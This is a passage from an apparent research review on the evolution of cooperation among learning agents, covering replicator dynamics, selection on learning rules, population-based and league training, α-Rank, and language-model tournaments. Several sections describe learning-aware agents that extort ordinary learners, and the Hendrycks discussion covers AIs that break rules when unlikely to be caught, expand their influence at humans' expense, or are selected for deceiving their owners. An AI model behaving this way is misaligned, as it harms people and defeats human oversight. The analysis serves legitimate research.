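Learners that start near certain cooperative strategies are sure to converge to them. Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning, Collusion, and the Folk Theorem*, studied agents that remember a fixed number of rounds and assign a probability to every pure strategy that uses this memory. Their theorem covers several learning rules, including gradient ascent and a discrete version of the replicator equation.

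Here, an equilibrium of the repeated game is strict if a player loses by any deviation that affects a situation the players actually encounter. This definition allows the ties that prevent any strategy from being an ESS in the error-free game. Learners that start close enough to such an equilibrium provably converge to it, or to strategies that lead to the same moves. As in one-shot games, learners with noisy gradient estimates still converge with high probability if their steps are small and shrink at a suitable rate.

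Patient learners with enough memory can therefore settle on almost any payoff that the folk theorem allows. Without mistakes, two patient TFT players form a strict equilibrium in this sense, and so do two ALLD players. Two players using the version of GTFT that Wolfe and Plotkin's learners approached do not, because every strategy earns the same against it.

The theorem doesn't establish how large the basins of attraction are, and Askenazi-Golan and colleagues cite a game whose only equilibrium is strict but attracts only a small neighbourhood. Starting near an equilibrium is also a demanding condition when there are many strategies, because an agent's starting probabilities have to be concentrated on the right ones. In a game with two actions, an agent that remembers one round has 32 pure strategies, counting the choice of first move, and an agent that remembers two rounds has over two million.

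### Predicting cooperation from replicator dynamics

Replicator dynamics can still help predict when learners will cooperate. Schaefer (2022), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, applied them to a population with only two strategies, ALLD and grim trigger, which cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. Suppose that exploiting a cooperator pays 1, mutual cooperation pays g, mutual defection pays 0, and being exploited costs s. If x is the share of grim trigger, its advantage over ALLD is

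x(g − 1 + δ) − (1 − x)(1 − δ)s.

The population moves to cooperation if x starts above some threshold and to defection if it starts below. Economists often use the sizes of these two ranges, called basins of attraction, to predict whether people will cooperate. Schaefer also accounted for how fast the population moves within each basin. He added up the speeds across each basin and divided the total for cooperation by the total for defection.

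This ratio can differ greatly between games with basins of similar size. For example, when δ = 0.9, g = 0.8 and s = 0.5, 93% of starting shares lead to cooperation and the ratio is about 1,500. Raising s to 2 lowers the share of starting points that lead to cooperation only to 78%, but the ratio falls to about 29.

Schaefer compared these predictions with pairs of Q-learners that remembered one round. He tested 150,000 combinations of payoffs and settings, running 100 games of a million rounds for each. Cooperative strategies began to appear when the ratio reached the product of δ/(1 − δ), the exploration rate and a constant that depends on the learning rate. The boundary was sharp when grim trigger was well worth playing, and less clear when it was barely worth playing.

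The match is weaker evidence for the theory than it first appears, because Schaefer estimated the constant from the same simulations and did not derive the rule from the learning process. Replicator dynamics predicted where cooperation would appear but not which strategies would sustain it. The cooperative learners rarely used the strategy in the model. Most used ALLC, win-stay lose-shift, or a strategy that alternates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Schaefer didn't count pairs of grim-trigger players as cooperative, because they never recover from a defection. When he included such unforgiving strategies, he found no similarly clear boundary.

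The Q-learners' cooperation rates also resembled those of people, with a correlation above 0.8 across 24 versions of the game from laboratory experiments.

### Would neural networks behave the same way?

The learners in these simulations are very small. Wolfe and Plotkin's agents have two adjustable numbers, Russell and colleagues' agents have a single probability of cooperating, and those of Barfuss and Meylahn and Schaefer each have a table of eight values. Wolfe and Plotkin note that letting strategies depend on a player's own last move would allow extortion strategies, which might change what happens in the unforgiving stage.

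Their agents also know their exact gradients. An agent that had to estimate its gradient from play would learn little about p in a population of defectors, because its opponents would rarely cooperate.

Cooperation recovers in their model because slow learners can stop forgiving defection and still reciprocate cooperation. In a neural network, the same parameters may affect both behaviours. An agent that learns to defect after a defection could then also learn to defect after cooperation, which would leave no reciprocators to restart cooperation.

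A softmax policy could change the result even without shared parameters. Wolfe and Plotkin's agents adjust p and q directly. With softmax policy gradient, a p of 0.001 or 0.999 would change about 500,000 times more slowly than it does under direct adjustment, for the same payoff gradient and learning rate. This would help reciprocators keep a high p while others defect, but it would also keep defectors at ALLD for much longer.

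## Which learning rules survive when selection acts on the rules themselves?

A learner that tries only to raise its own payoff often earns less in the long run than one with other aims. In several repeated games, a learner that also takes its partner's payoff into account does better, and in some games a noisy learner does better than a precise one. But most of these results come from contests between two learning rules, and adding a third could overturn some of them.

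To study selection on learning rules, researchers add a second, slower process to the usual model. In the fast process, two agents play a game, and each adjusts its strategy by its own learning rule. In the slow process, agents copy or replace rules according to the rules' payoffs. A rule's payoff against another rule is the average payoff an agent using it gets after a given number of learning steps with a partner using the other. These payoffs form a table like the ones for strategies, and the ESS conditions apply to it in the same way.

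A study tests whether a new learning rule can invade a population by calculating what a few users of that rule would earn among the residents. Some studies only compare the outcomes different learners reach, which doesn't show which rule would spread.

### Selfish and fair-minded learners

McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, tested whether selfish learning resists a rule that favors both a high total payoff and equal shares. The players started with random memory-one strategies and learned by local search. At each step, a player tried a random nearby strategy, with each probability at most 0.1 from its current value, and kept it if it did better by the player's own standard.

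A selfish learner tries to raise its own payoff. A fair-minded learner tries either to raise the two players' total payoff or to reduce the gap between their payoffs. If the gap is d, it tries to raise the total with probability e^(−d²/(2σ²)), where σ sets how much inequality it tolerates. With σ = 0.1, the value for the donation game, it always tries to raise the total when payoffs are equal, but does so only about 1% of the time when the gap is 0.3.

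With b = 2 and c = 1, about 6% of 100,000 selfish pairs ended in mutual cooperation and nearly all the others in mutual defection. When one learner was fair-minded, more than 99% of pairs reached the efficient outcome.

The fair-minded learner can lead a selfish partner out of defection. When both always defect, their payoffs are equal, so the fair-minded learner tries to raise their combined payoff and starts to cooperate occasionally. The selfish partner exploits this, which opens a gap between their payoffs, and the fair-minded learner changes its strategy to close it. Eventually it rewards cooperation enough that the selfish partner gains by cooperating too. Two selfish learners that start from defection keep defecting.

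Learners need to aim for both a high total payoff and equal payoffs. A learner that pursued only the total ended up cooperating unconditionally while its partner defected, and one that pursued only equality got equal but low payoffs.

Rounded payoffs for the donation game show why the fair-minded rule spreads.

| Payoff to the row rule | against selfish | against fair-minded |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.06 | 1 |
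| Fair-minded | 1 | 1 |

A fair-minded mutant spreads among selfish learners because it earns far more with them than they earn with one another, although it did not earn more than its selfish partner in any of the games. A selfish mutant among fair-minded learners earns about as much as they do, but selfish learners do badly against each other, so they cannot invade under the second ESS condition.

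The result reverses if agents judge their rules too soon. If they judge within about 20 learning steps, selfish learning wins because the fair-minded learner has given up some payoff and its partner has not yet responded. If they wait somewhat longer, whichever rule is already common wins. After about 60 steps, the fair-minded rule wins from any starting share. Selfish learning therefore survives if rules change about as fast as strategies.

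McAvoy and colleagues repeated the test in other games. In a stag hunt, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and mutual cooperation has the higher payoff. Outcomes in the snowdrift game have the same ranking as in hawk-dove. In the hero game, both players do best when they choose different actions, but one role has a higher payoff. "Taking turns" means alternating between the two roles.

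| Game | Efficient outcomes, two selfish learners | Efficient outcomes, one fair-minded learner | Result if rules change slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | 6% | over 99% | fair-minded rule takes over |
| Prisoner's dilemma, taking turns is worse than mutual defection | 3% | 20% | fair-minded rule takes over |
| Prisoner's dilemma, taking turns is best | 5% | over 99% | fair-minded rule takes over |
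| Stag hunt, two versions | 63% and 38% | 90% and 60% | fair-minded rule takes over |
| Snowdrift, mutual cooperation is best | 25% | 98% | fair-minded rule takes over |
| Snowdrift, taking turns is best | over 99% | over 99% | nearly neutral |
| Hero game | over 99% | over 99% | nearly neutral |

Selfish learning remains competitive in the last two games because pairs of selfish learners already reach the highest total payoff. They often split it unequally, but selection depends only on a rule's average payoff, and a selfish learner gets the better role about half the time.

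One weakness of the comparison is that McAvoy and colleagues chose σ separately for each game, usually to maximise the fair-minded learner's payoff against a selfish one. They report similar results with σ = 0.25 in all the main examples, which suggests this tuning did not determine the outcome. The fair-minded rule also requires an agent to know how its partner's payoff would change, information a selfish learner does not need.

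They also reanalysed an experiment in which people played 60 rounds against a computer program without knowing what their opponent was. Both an extortionate program and a generous one made full cooperation the most profitable response. People's cooperation rose from 31% to 85% against the generous program but stayed at about a third against the extortionate one, as fair-minded learning predicts. However, only 28 people played against these two programs.

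### When noisy learning pays

A learner can also gain by responding less reliably to its own payoffs. *Evolution of boundedly rational learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2025) studies agents that occasionally compare their current action in a one-shot game with the alternative. If the alternative would earn d more, the agent switches with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where β is its sensitivity to that difference. An agent with β = 0 switches at random, and one with a very high β nearly always picks the better action.

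Consider a snowdrift game in which two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn nothing. If only one player defects, the defector earns 1.5 and the cooperator 0.1. *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, a revised version of the same study, compares sensitivities of 2 and 16 in this game. The formula for switching gives these long-run payoffs:

| Payoff to the row learner | against β = 2 | against β = 16 |
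|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 0.618 | 0.735 |
| β = 16 | 0.628 | 0.727 |

Each learner does better if its sensitivity differs from its partner's. When the less sensitive, noisier learner cooperates and its partner defects, switching to defection would lower its payoff by only 0.1, and it switches 45% of the times it reconsiders. Its more sensitive partner then usually switches to cooperation, which gives the noisy learner the better role. The noisy learner is less likely to leave that role, because leaving would lower its payoff by 0.5. Neither sensitivity is an ESS. If only these two exist, replicator dynamics lead to a mixture with about 55% sensitive learners.

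Couto and colleagues then let sensitivity evolve in small steps. In this snowdrift game, it settled at 5.58, where neither slightly noisier nor slightly more precise mutants could invade. In most prisoner's dilemmas, sensitivity kept rising, so agents defected more and everyone's payoff fell. It stayed finite only in those where defecting against a cooperator gains little. In those games, a noisy learner's occasional cooperation makes its partner cooperate more.

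In one stag hunt, the population approached a sensitivity of 3.01 and then branched into nearly random learners and very sensitive ones. The random learners sometimes cooperate by chance and their sensitive partners follow, so pairs reach the better equilibrium more often. Average payoffs rose after the split. Couto and colleagues also found all three patterns in three-player public goods games.

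### Evolutionarily stable preferences

Economists had already asked a similar question about preferences. An agent's preferences determine what it tries to achieve, but its material payoff determines whether those preferences spread. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) reviews this work and applies the ESS test to the preferences.

Suppose two agents fish in the same lake. An agent that puts in effort x while the other puts in y earns (10 − y/2)x − x². Two agents that each maximise their own payoff put in 4 and earn 16. A spiteful mutant maximises its own payoff minus half of the other agent's. If the mutant and a payoff-maximising resident can observe each other's preferences and play the resulting equilibrium, the mutant puts in 4.52 and the resident cuts back to 3.87. The mutant can invade because it earns 16.02, more than the 16 that residents earn against each other.

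Spiteful agents don't take over, because they earn 14.81 each against one another, while a payoff maximiser earns 14.98 against a spiteful agent. If these are the only two types, the population settles at about 13% spiteful agents.

When agents can put any weight, positive or negative, on each other's payoffs, the stable weight in this example is −0.2. Everyone then earns about 15.6, less than if they all maximised only their own payoffs. Some altruism is stable instead if one agent's effort makes the other's more productive.

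These results hold only if partners react to an agent's preferences. Alger explains that if agents cannot observe each other's preferences and meet at random, payoff maximisers resist all mutants with continuous preferences, except those that could behave the same way. If agents tend to meet others of their own type, the stable preferences also give weight to what the agent would earn if its partner acted as it does.

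A learning rule can influence a partner who doesn't know the rule, because the partner adapts to the behaviour the rule produces. The fair-minded learner and the noisy learner both gain this way, although neither tries to predict what its partner will learn.

### Learners that anticipate other learners

Other rules make that prediction explicitly. An early example is learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2017. Instead of treating its partner's parameters θ₂ as fixed, a LOLA agent assumes that its partner is about to take a gradient step, and chooses its own parameters θ₁ to increase

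v₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇v₂),

where v₁ and v₂ are the two payoffs, η is the partner's learning rate and ∇v₂ is the partner's payoff gradient. If the step is small, this adds η∇v₁·∇v₂ to the agent's payoff, with both gradients taken with respect to the partner's parameters.

In the one-shot donation game, LOLA's added term doesn't depend on the agent's own strategy, so LOLA agents still learn to defect. In the repeated game, an agent that reciprocates more gives its partner a stronger incentive to cooperate, so the added term can favour reciprocity.

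*Sociodynamics of Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame, 2026) simulates populations of 200,000 agents that use softmax policy gradient or LOLA. At each step, the agents play a one-shot game in random pairs, and then every agent updates its policy.

In their stag hunt, hunting hare always gives a reward of 1, while hunting stag gives more than 1 if the partner also hunts stag and nothing otherwise. If a stag is worth 1.8, hunting it is better only when the partner does so more than about 56% of the time, so an even mix favours hare. Starting from policies centred on an even mix, policy gradient agents all learned to hunt hare, and LOLA agents all learned to hunt stag. When a mixed population contained enough LOLA agents, they drew the policy gradient agents towards stag too.

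LOLA did not help in hawk-dove. Under both policy gradient and LOLA, the population split into near-pure hawks and near-pure doves, but the average took longer to stabilise with LOLA. In self-play, a LOLA policy learned to play hawk about 70% of the time, because each copy learned as if the other would back down. With the hawk-dove payoffs used earlier, each copy would earn 0.02, compared with 0.5 at the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, policy gradient produced three groups that each nearly always played one action, while all the LOLA agents learned to play each action a third of the time.

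Each agent kept its learning rule throughout, so Bouteiller and colleagues compare outcomes but do not test whether one rule could invade a population using the other. Selection might have had little effect in these games. LOLA and policy gradient agents earn the same once everyone hunts stag. In an evenly mixed hawk-dove population, each type of learner made up about half of the hawks and half of the doves, so neither type held the better role more often.

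LOLA also requires access to the partner's parameters. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that does not. Its learning-aware agent plays a series of games with a partner that updates its policy between games. The agent maximises its total payoff over the series, so it can learn to influence those updates.

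In the repeated donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, learning-aware agents learned to extort ordinary gradient learners, even when they started by always defecting. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, they learned to cooperate. Learning-aware agents also came to cooperate with one another when they trained in a group that included ordinary learners, but they kept defecting when the group had only learning-aware agents. In the mixed group, they stopped defecting because they could gain more by extorting the ordinary learners, and they moved from extortion to cooperation because they also played against each other.

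Meulemans and colleagues explain LOLA's success in the repeated prisoner's dilemma in a similar way. When a LOLA agent predicts its partner's learning only a few gradient steps ahead, the predicted partner is still much like the real one, which is itself hard to extort, so the two agents cooperate. When it predicts 20 steps ahead, the predicted partner has given in to extortion. The agents then try to extort each other, and both earn little.

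This study also compares outcomes but does not test invasion. Learning-aware agents would probably spread while there were many ordinary learners to extort. It is unknown whether they would drive out the ordinary learners, whose presence helps learning-aware agents learn to cooperate.

### The choice of rival rules

The main objection to all these results is that a rule's stability depends on which other rules the model allows. In the donation game, for example, the fair-minded rule is stable against selfish learning, but not against unconditional cooperators, which always cooperate and never learn. A fair-minded agent learns to cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, so they earn 1 each, as do two unconditional cooperators. Unconditional cooperators therefore do as well as the fair-minded residents. Selfish learners earn 2 against unconditional cooperators, so they could then invade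 indirectly, as ALLD can invade TFT.

A third rule can invade selfish learning in the hero game, where selfish learning had looked safe. In the version that McAvoy and colleagues simulated, the two roles are worth 3 and 2. A stubborn agent, which never learns and always insists on the better role, earns 3 against a selfish learner, which learns to take the other role. Selfish learners average only 2.5 with one another, so stubborn agents can invade. But two stubborn agents earn only 1 each when they meet, so the population settles at one third stubborn agents.

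*Evolving Rules* (Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang, 2025) models firms that choose how much to produce and occasionally change their learning rules. A firm either chooses the best response to the other firms' last outputs or imitates the most profitable firm. When firms with fixed rules compete, imitators earn more, so an earlier paper had conjectured that imitation would take over. Ding and colleagues found that either rule can replace the other.

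For example, suppose two firms earn 12 − Q on each unit, where Q is their total output. Best responders settle at 4 units each and earn 16. Imitators end up at 6 units each and earn nothing, because the firm that produces more always has the higher profit, even as it lowers profits for both. If one imitator switches to best response, it cuts its output to 3 and earns 9, while the other earns 18. But if the remaining imitator has just spent ten rounds earning nothing, its average over all eleven rounds is only 1.6, so best response looks better and it may switch too. A best responder that switches to imitation keeps producing 4 units and earning 16, so nothing prevents the switch.

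Juang and Sabourian reached a different conclusion in 2021 for a model with a rich set of rules. They proved that the selected outcome is the one in which the worst-off agent earns the most. Here, that means each firm produces 3 units and earns a profit of 18. Ding and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't apply when best response and imitation are the only rules. The two models also make different assumptions about mistakes, so the set of rules may not fully explain why their results differ.

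One reply to the objection is to test a rule against a very broad class of rivals, as in the result for unobservable preferences. He and Libgober (2020), in *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications*, do this for agents that learn how the world works from data. They show that an agent that considers the correct model can resist every mutant with fixed beliefs and still lose to a mutant that learns from data under false assumptions.

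One example is a mutant that believes its results depend only on its own actions. In each environment, its mistaken inferences lead it to the action that would be best to commit to, given how a correct learner responds. In the lake example, that action is an effort of 4.29, which earns 16.07 once a payoff maximiser has adapted to it. With random matching, such mutants can invade unless correct learners already earn the most that commitment could bring. A broad test can therefore show that no simple rule is safe without identifying a safe rule.

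Another reply is to vary one feature of a rule continuously, as Couto and colleagues do with sensitivity. This covers every rival that differs only in that feature, but no others. A developer can also limit the test to the learning rules that other developers actually use. Four algorithms require a table of only sixteen payoffs, but the developer must extend the table and repeat the test whenever someone introduces another.

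## When are AI policies really copied and selected?

Developers copy successful AI systems and drop unsuccessful ones, but they mostly judge success by a score on a fixed task. If each policy's score doesn't depend on the other policies, the replicator equation predicts only that the highest scorer takes over, and an invasion test adds nothing to that prediction. In games, where success depends on the other policies, developers more often train new policies than copy good ones.

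| Process | What is copied | What counts as success | Where variation comes from | Do other policies affect success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population-based training | a stronger network's weights and settings | usually a score on a task | random changes to settings, further training | only if the networks play one another |
| League training | each agent's own past versions | wins against the league | gradient learning, restarts | yes |
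| Policy-space response oracles | usually nothing | payoff against a mixture of the pool | training a best reply | yes |
| Deployment | weights, designs and methods | adoption | developers' and users' changes | yes, because they compete for users |

### Copying inside a training run

In population-based training, many networks learn the same task in parallel, each with its own settings, such as the learning rate. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) tested this method on populations of 10 to 80 game-playing agents. In one version, an agent in the bottom fifth picks a random agent from the top fifth and copies its weights and settings. It then randomly multiplies each setting by 0.8 or 1.2 and continues learning by gradient steps. On a set of 3D navigation tasks, 40 agents that copied one another reached 106% of human performance, compared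 with 93% for 40 that did not.

Copying by rank doesn't quite follow the replicator equation. Suppose a fifth of the agents score 10, three fifths score 9 and a fifth score 0. The average is 7.4, so under the replicator equation the agents that score 9 become more common. Under the rule of fifths, the agents that score 0 copy those that score 10, and the share that scores 9 stays the same. The agents that score 9 are then at the bottom and start to disappear.

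These agents played alone, whereas in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, an agent's success depended on the rest of the population. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents on Capture the Flag, a team video game, with teammates and opponents of similar skill from the same population. Each agent learned to maximise its own internal reward, which put weights on events such as capturing a flag. Population-based training changed those weights according to how often the agent's team won. This resembles the two-speed models of selection among learning rules. But teammates won or lost together, so an agent could not gain by exploiting its partner, whereas it could in a prisoner's dilemma.

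Developers have seldom used the method on language models. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, tested it with eight copies of a small model. Because test scores are noisy, a model must be in the bottom quarter and trail the best by more than a set margin before it copies a better one. If the gap is smaller, only the model's settings may change. The table gives average accuracy on logic puzzles late in training, with equal computing time for each method.

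| Method | Well-tuned starting settings | Poor starting settings |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models trained separately | 75.4% | 40.9% |
| Copying, no mutation of settings | 77.7% | 70.1% |
| Copying and mutation | 77.6% | 76.4% |

With poor settings, the separate models improved at first and then got much worse. Copying prevented most of this decline, because a failing model could restart from a copy of one that was still doing well. But each model solved its puzzles alone, so this kind of selection doesn't show which strategies would survive in a repeated game.

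In *PopuLoRA* (Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026), language models' success depends on other models. One population sets problems and another solves them, and the method replaces members of both with mutated or combined versions. The problems kept getting harder and the solvers' success rate rose and fell, whereas a single model that set its own problems settled on easy ones.

### Leagues and best replies

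A policy that trains only against its current self may learn to beat its latest version but lose the ability to beat earlier ones. In 2019, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues addressed this with a league of players, described in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Their system, AlphaStar, reached the top human rank in the strategy game. The league trained twelve agents at once: three "main agents" that played against themselves and past versions of every agent, three "main exploiters" that looked for weaknesses in the current main agents, and six "league exploiters" that did the same for the whole league. Each agent periodically added a frozen copy of itself to the league, which had almost 900 players after 44 days.

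No agent in this league copied a more successful one. Frozen players stayed in the league however badly they played, and exploiters restarted from a policy trained on human games, not from the current champion. A player that beat the main agents played them more often, but it did not gain more copies of itself.

In a smaller test, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' Elo rating, which measures strength from match results, from 1540 to 1824. Another comparison showed the forgetting. Agents trained by self-play alone were rated almost as high as agents trained on a mixture of self-play and games against past versions, but they won only 46% of games against the past version that was hardest for them, compared with 71% for the mixture.

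League training can make a policy harder to exploit without making it resistant to invasion. In a two-player game described in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a new agent learned to beat a frozen league policy about 94% of the time by training against it.

Some current leagues remove weak members. In *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a poker agent in training regularly plays every member of a fixed-size league and replaces the lowest-rated one if its own rating is higher. Such ratings depend on who else is in the league. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) covers 1.33 million games of the card game Exploding Kittens. Changing the share of training games an agent played against fixed outside opponents, rather than copies of itself, made it the best against four outsiders but one of the weakest against the other trained agents.

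Policy-space response oracles, which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, search for successful invaders more systematically. The method starts with a small pool of policies, simulates games between them to fill in a payoff table, and uses the table to choose a mixture of those policies. It then trains a new policy to do as well as possible against that mixture, adds it to the pool and repeats. In rock-paper-scissors, a pool that starts with rock adds paper and then scissors. The equilibrium mixture is a third of each, and no new policy can beat it.

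This method can use the replicator equation, but only to calculate the mixture. One option in Lanctot and colleagues' paper runs replicator dynamics on the payoff table and keeps every policy's weight above a minimum. This changes the weights without copying any policy.

In a current version, *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes each new policy as a program. The method was tested in 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against 43 hand-written programs. The standard method with neural networks lost by 423 points to its hardest opponent, while the programs improved by an evolutionary search lost by 25 to theirs. That search does copy policies, because it picks high-scoring programs and asks the language model to modify them. However, all the candidates face the same fixed mixture, so they don't affect one another's scores.

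The evolved policies won by only 50 points on average against the 43 programs, while a simpler method, in which the language model revised losing programs, won by 160. Hennes, Li and colleagues explain that weak opponents lose their weight in the mixture, so the search does little to favor policies that exploit them.

### Ranking policies with an imaginary population

Researchers also use selection as a calculation to rank existing policies. *α-Rank*, a method proposed by Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), needs only a table of what each policy earns against each other policy. For a game between two players in the same position, it works as follows.

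1. Imagine a population of m agents that all use the same policy.
2. Now and then, one agent switches to another policy at random. Mutants are as rare as in the earlier calculation for ALLD, TFT and ALLC, and agents copy one another by the same rule, except that a number α multiplies the payoff gap and so sets how strongly payoffs affect copying.
3. Let d be what a mutant earns against a resident minus what the resident earns against the mutant. The number of mutants is always e^(αd) times as likely to rise by one as to fall by one. A single mutant therefore takes over with probability (1 − e^(−αd))/(1 − e^(−mαd)), or 1/m if d is zero. This is called the fixation probability.
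4. The fixation probabilities determine what share of its time the population spends at each policy in the long run. The policy with the largest share ranks first.

For example, suppose policy A wins 60% of its games against B, B wins 75% against C, and C wins 90% against A. Let payoffs be win rates, m = 50 and α = 1. If everyone uses A, a C mutant has d = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and takes over with probability 55%. A B mutant takes over from C with probability 39%, and an A mutant takes over from B with probability 18%. A mutant that loses to the residents has a chance of at most about 1 in 100,000 of taking over. The population therefore keeps moving from A to C to B and back to A, and it stays longest at B because B is the hardest to replace.

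| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time, α = 0.01 | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| Share of time, α = 1 | 18% | 56% | 26% |
| Share of time, α = 10 | 32% | 37% | 32% |
| Share of time, α = 100 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Nash equilibrium mixture | 33% | 53% | 13% |

Payoffs hardly matter when α is very low. When α is very high, any mutant that beats the residents even slightly is almost certain to take over, so all three policies are equally easy to replace. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend raising α until the ranking stops changing, which ranks these three policies equally. They also got an equal ranking for a version of rock-paper-scissors whose Nash equilibrium plays the three moves with very different probabilities.

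They also ranked 56 versions of the chess program AlphaZero, saved at different points in its training. The last version ranked first, with the population spending 39% of the time on it, but one saved 86% of the way through training ranked above several later ones. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) applied α-Rank to 16 game-playing algorithms, and *Verification Required* (2026) applied it to AI models in a study of persuasion.

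This one-population version is a poor guide to cooperation because d leaves out what two copies of the same policy earn together. That doesn't matter for win rates, since every policy breaks even against itself. But in the repeated donation game, ALLD earns slightly more than TFT when they meet, so with α high enough, α-Rank gives ALLD all the weight, even though two TFT players earn far more than two ALLD players. The earlier calculation without mistakes favoured TFT because each policy's payoff there came from meeting the whole population, including copies of itself.

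### Selection after release

Companies release models, replace old ones and imitate their rivals, and users choose among the results. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection may come to dominate AI development because designs vary, companies with weaker designs copy stronger ones, and competition pushes everyone to adopt whatever works best. Hendrycks adds the premise that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

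In this argument, "selfish" refers to how AI systems treat humans. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates it, describes selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at humans' expense. Two AI agents could reciprocate perfectly with each other and still be selfish in this sense, so cooperation between agents in a repeated game would not refute the argument.

Hendrycks compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught, and argues that the second will generally do better because it has more options. Whether it does better depends on enforcement. If breaking a rule adds 10 to its payoff and getting caught subtracts 100, the second agent gains from breaking the rule only when the chance of getting caught is below 10%.

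In *The selfish machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object that selection among AI systems is more like domestication than natural selection. Developers and customers choose with foresight, and they may choose obedient systems even in a fiercely competitive market. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous. Their objection is strongest for traits that buyers can see. If an agent gets better results by deceiving people and its owner sees only the results, the owner may select for deception without meaning to.

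Even if the argument is right, it does not make the ESS conditions apply to released models. An ESS has to resist rare mutants, but a company can move all its users to a new version at once, so the new version doesn't have to succeed while it is rare.

Fitness in this setting is adoption, which need not rise with payoff in a repeated game. Suppose customers' agents play long repeated donation games with b = 3 and c = 1, and nearly all of them use TFT. A customer who switches to an agent that always defects loses about 2 per round. But if that agent comes free with software the customer already has, saving 3 per round, the customer still gains about 1 per round by switching. Adoption would follow the replicator equation if customers chose agents mainly by their payoffs against other agents, and switched more readily when the difference in payoffs was larger.

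In 2025, Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg traced the family trees of about 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and adapt one another's. Related models resembled each other, but models changed quickly from parent to child and tended to change in particular directions, such as from multilingual to English-only. This is evidence of inheritance and directed mutation, not of selection. To show selection, researchers would have to find that a trait brings a model more users or descendants. They can't establish this for cooperation from download counts alone, because models that treat other agents differently also differ in price, ability and marketing.

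## What do evolutionary tournaments between language models show?

Evolutionary tournaments show which of a few fixed agents would spread if people copied the ones with higher payoffs. In long two-player games without mistakes, language models told to play aggressively usually lose to models told to cooperate. Defection does better when matches are very short, and selfish agents do better in large groups. The results also depend on how researchers word the prompts, which strategies they enter and what units they use for the payoffs.

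In the usual design, researchers prompt a language model to adopt some attitude and have it play repeated games against other models or hand-written strategies. They record each type's average payoff against each other type in a table, then run replicator dynamics or a finite-population model on it, much as α-Rank does. The models keep the same weights and instructions throughout, so selection can change a type's share of the population but not how it plays. The results therefore don't show how the same models would play if developers trained them on their payoffs.

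Most of these studies use a prisoner's dilemma in which a player gets 5 points for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited.

### Match length and the list of entrants

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven tournaments in which language models made almost 32,000 decisions. Six had 24 agents: two copies each of two language models and ten hand-written strategies. The strategies included tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift, a random player, and a "Bayesian" player that guesses its opponent's strategy and picks the best response. The language models were told the probability that a match would end after each round.

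Each tournament had five phases. In each phase, all the agents played one another, and the number of copies of each type then changed in proportion to the square of its payoff relative to the average. The four tournaments with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini had these results.

| Chance of ending after each round | Cooperation, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cooperation, GPT-4o mini | Final copies, Gemini | Final copies, GPT | Most common type at the end |
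|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 | Bayesian, 7 copies |
| 10%, random player added back each phase | 84% | 87% | 3 | 2 | Bayesian and GTFT, 4 each |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 | none, all types kept 2 copies |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 | Gemini |

Cooperation collapsed when each round had a 75% chance of ending the match, which fits the classical theory. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat is a best reply to itself only if that chance is at most one third. Gemini almost always defected in these short matches, while GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and had disappeared from the population by the third phase.

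Gemini also succeeded partly because ALLD was not among the entrants. Gemini played almost exactly as ALLD would have, so ALLD would probably have done about as well. The other eight survivors were copies of suspicious tit-for-tat, which also defects in the first round. Once only these two types remained, they earned nearly the same, so Gemini's 16 to 8 lead is weak evidence that it was the better strategy.

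Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that a 25% chance of ending is especially good for stability, because the population did not change. Rounding could explain the lack of change. A type with two copies keeps exactly two unless its payoff is at least 12% above the average or more than 13% below it. Smaller advantages would add up over time under the replicator equation, but here rounding erased them in every phase.

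The tournament with mutation was also a narrow test, because every mutant was the same random player, a type that selection was already removing.

Each tournament ran only once, which makes small differences hard to interpret. GPT-4o mini rose from two copies to three in the ordinary tournament with a 10% chance of ending. In the seventh tournament, which had the same chance of ending, it fell from four to three. Its opponents there were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, the Bayesian player and the random player. The difference may be due to the change of opponents or to luck.

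### Aggressive and cooperative prompts

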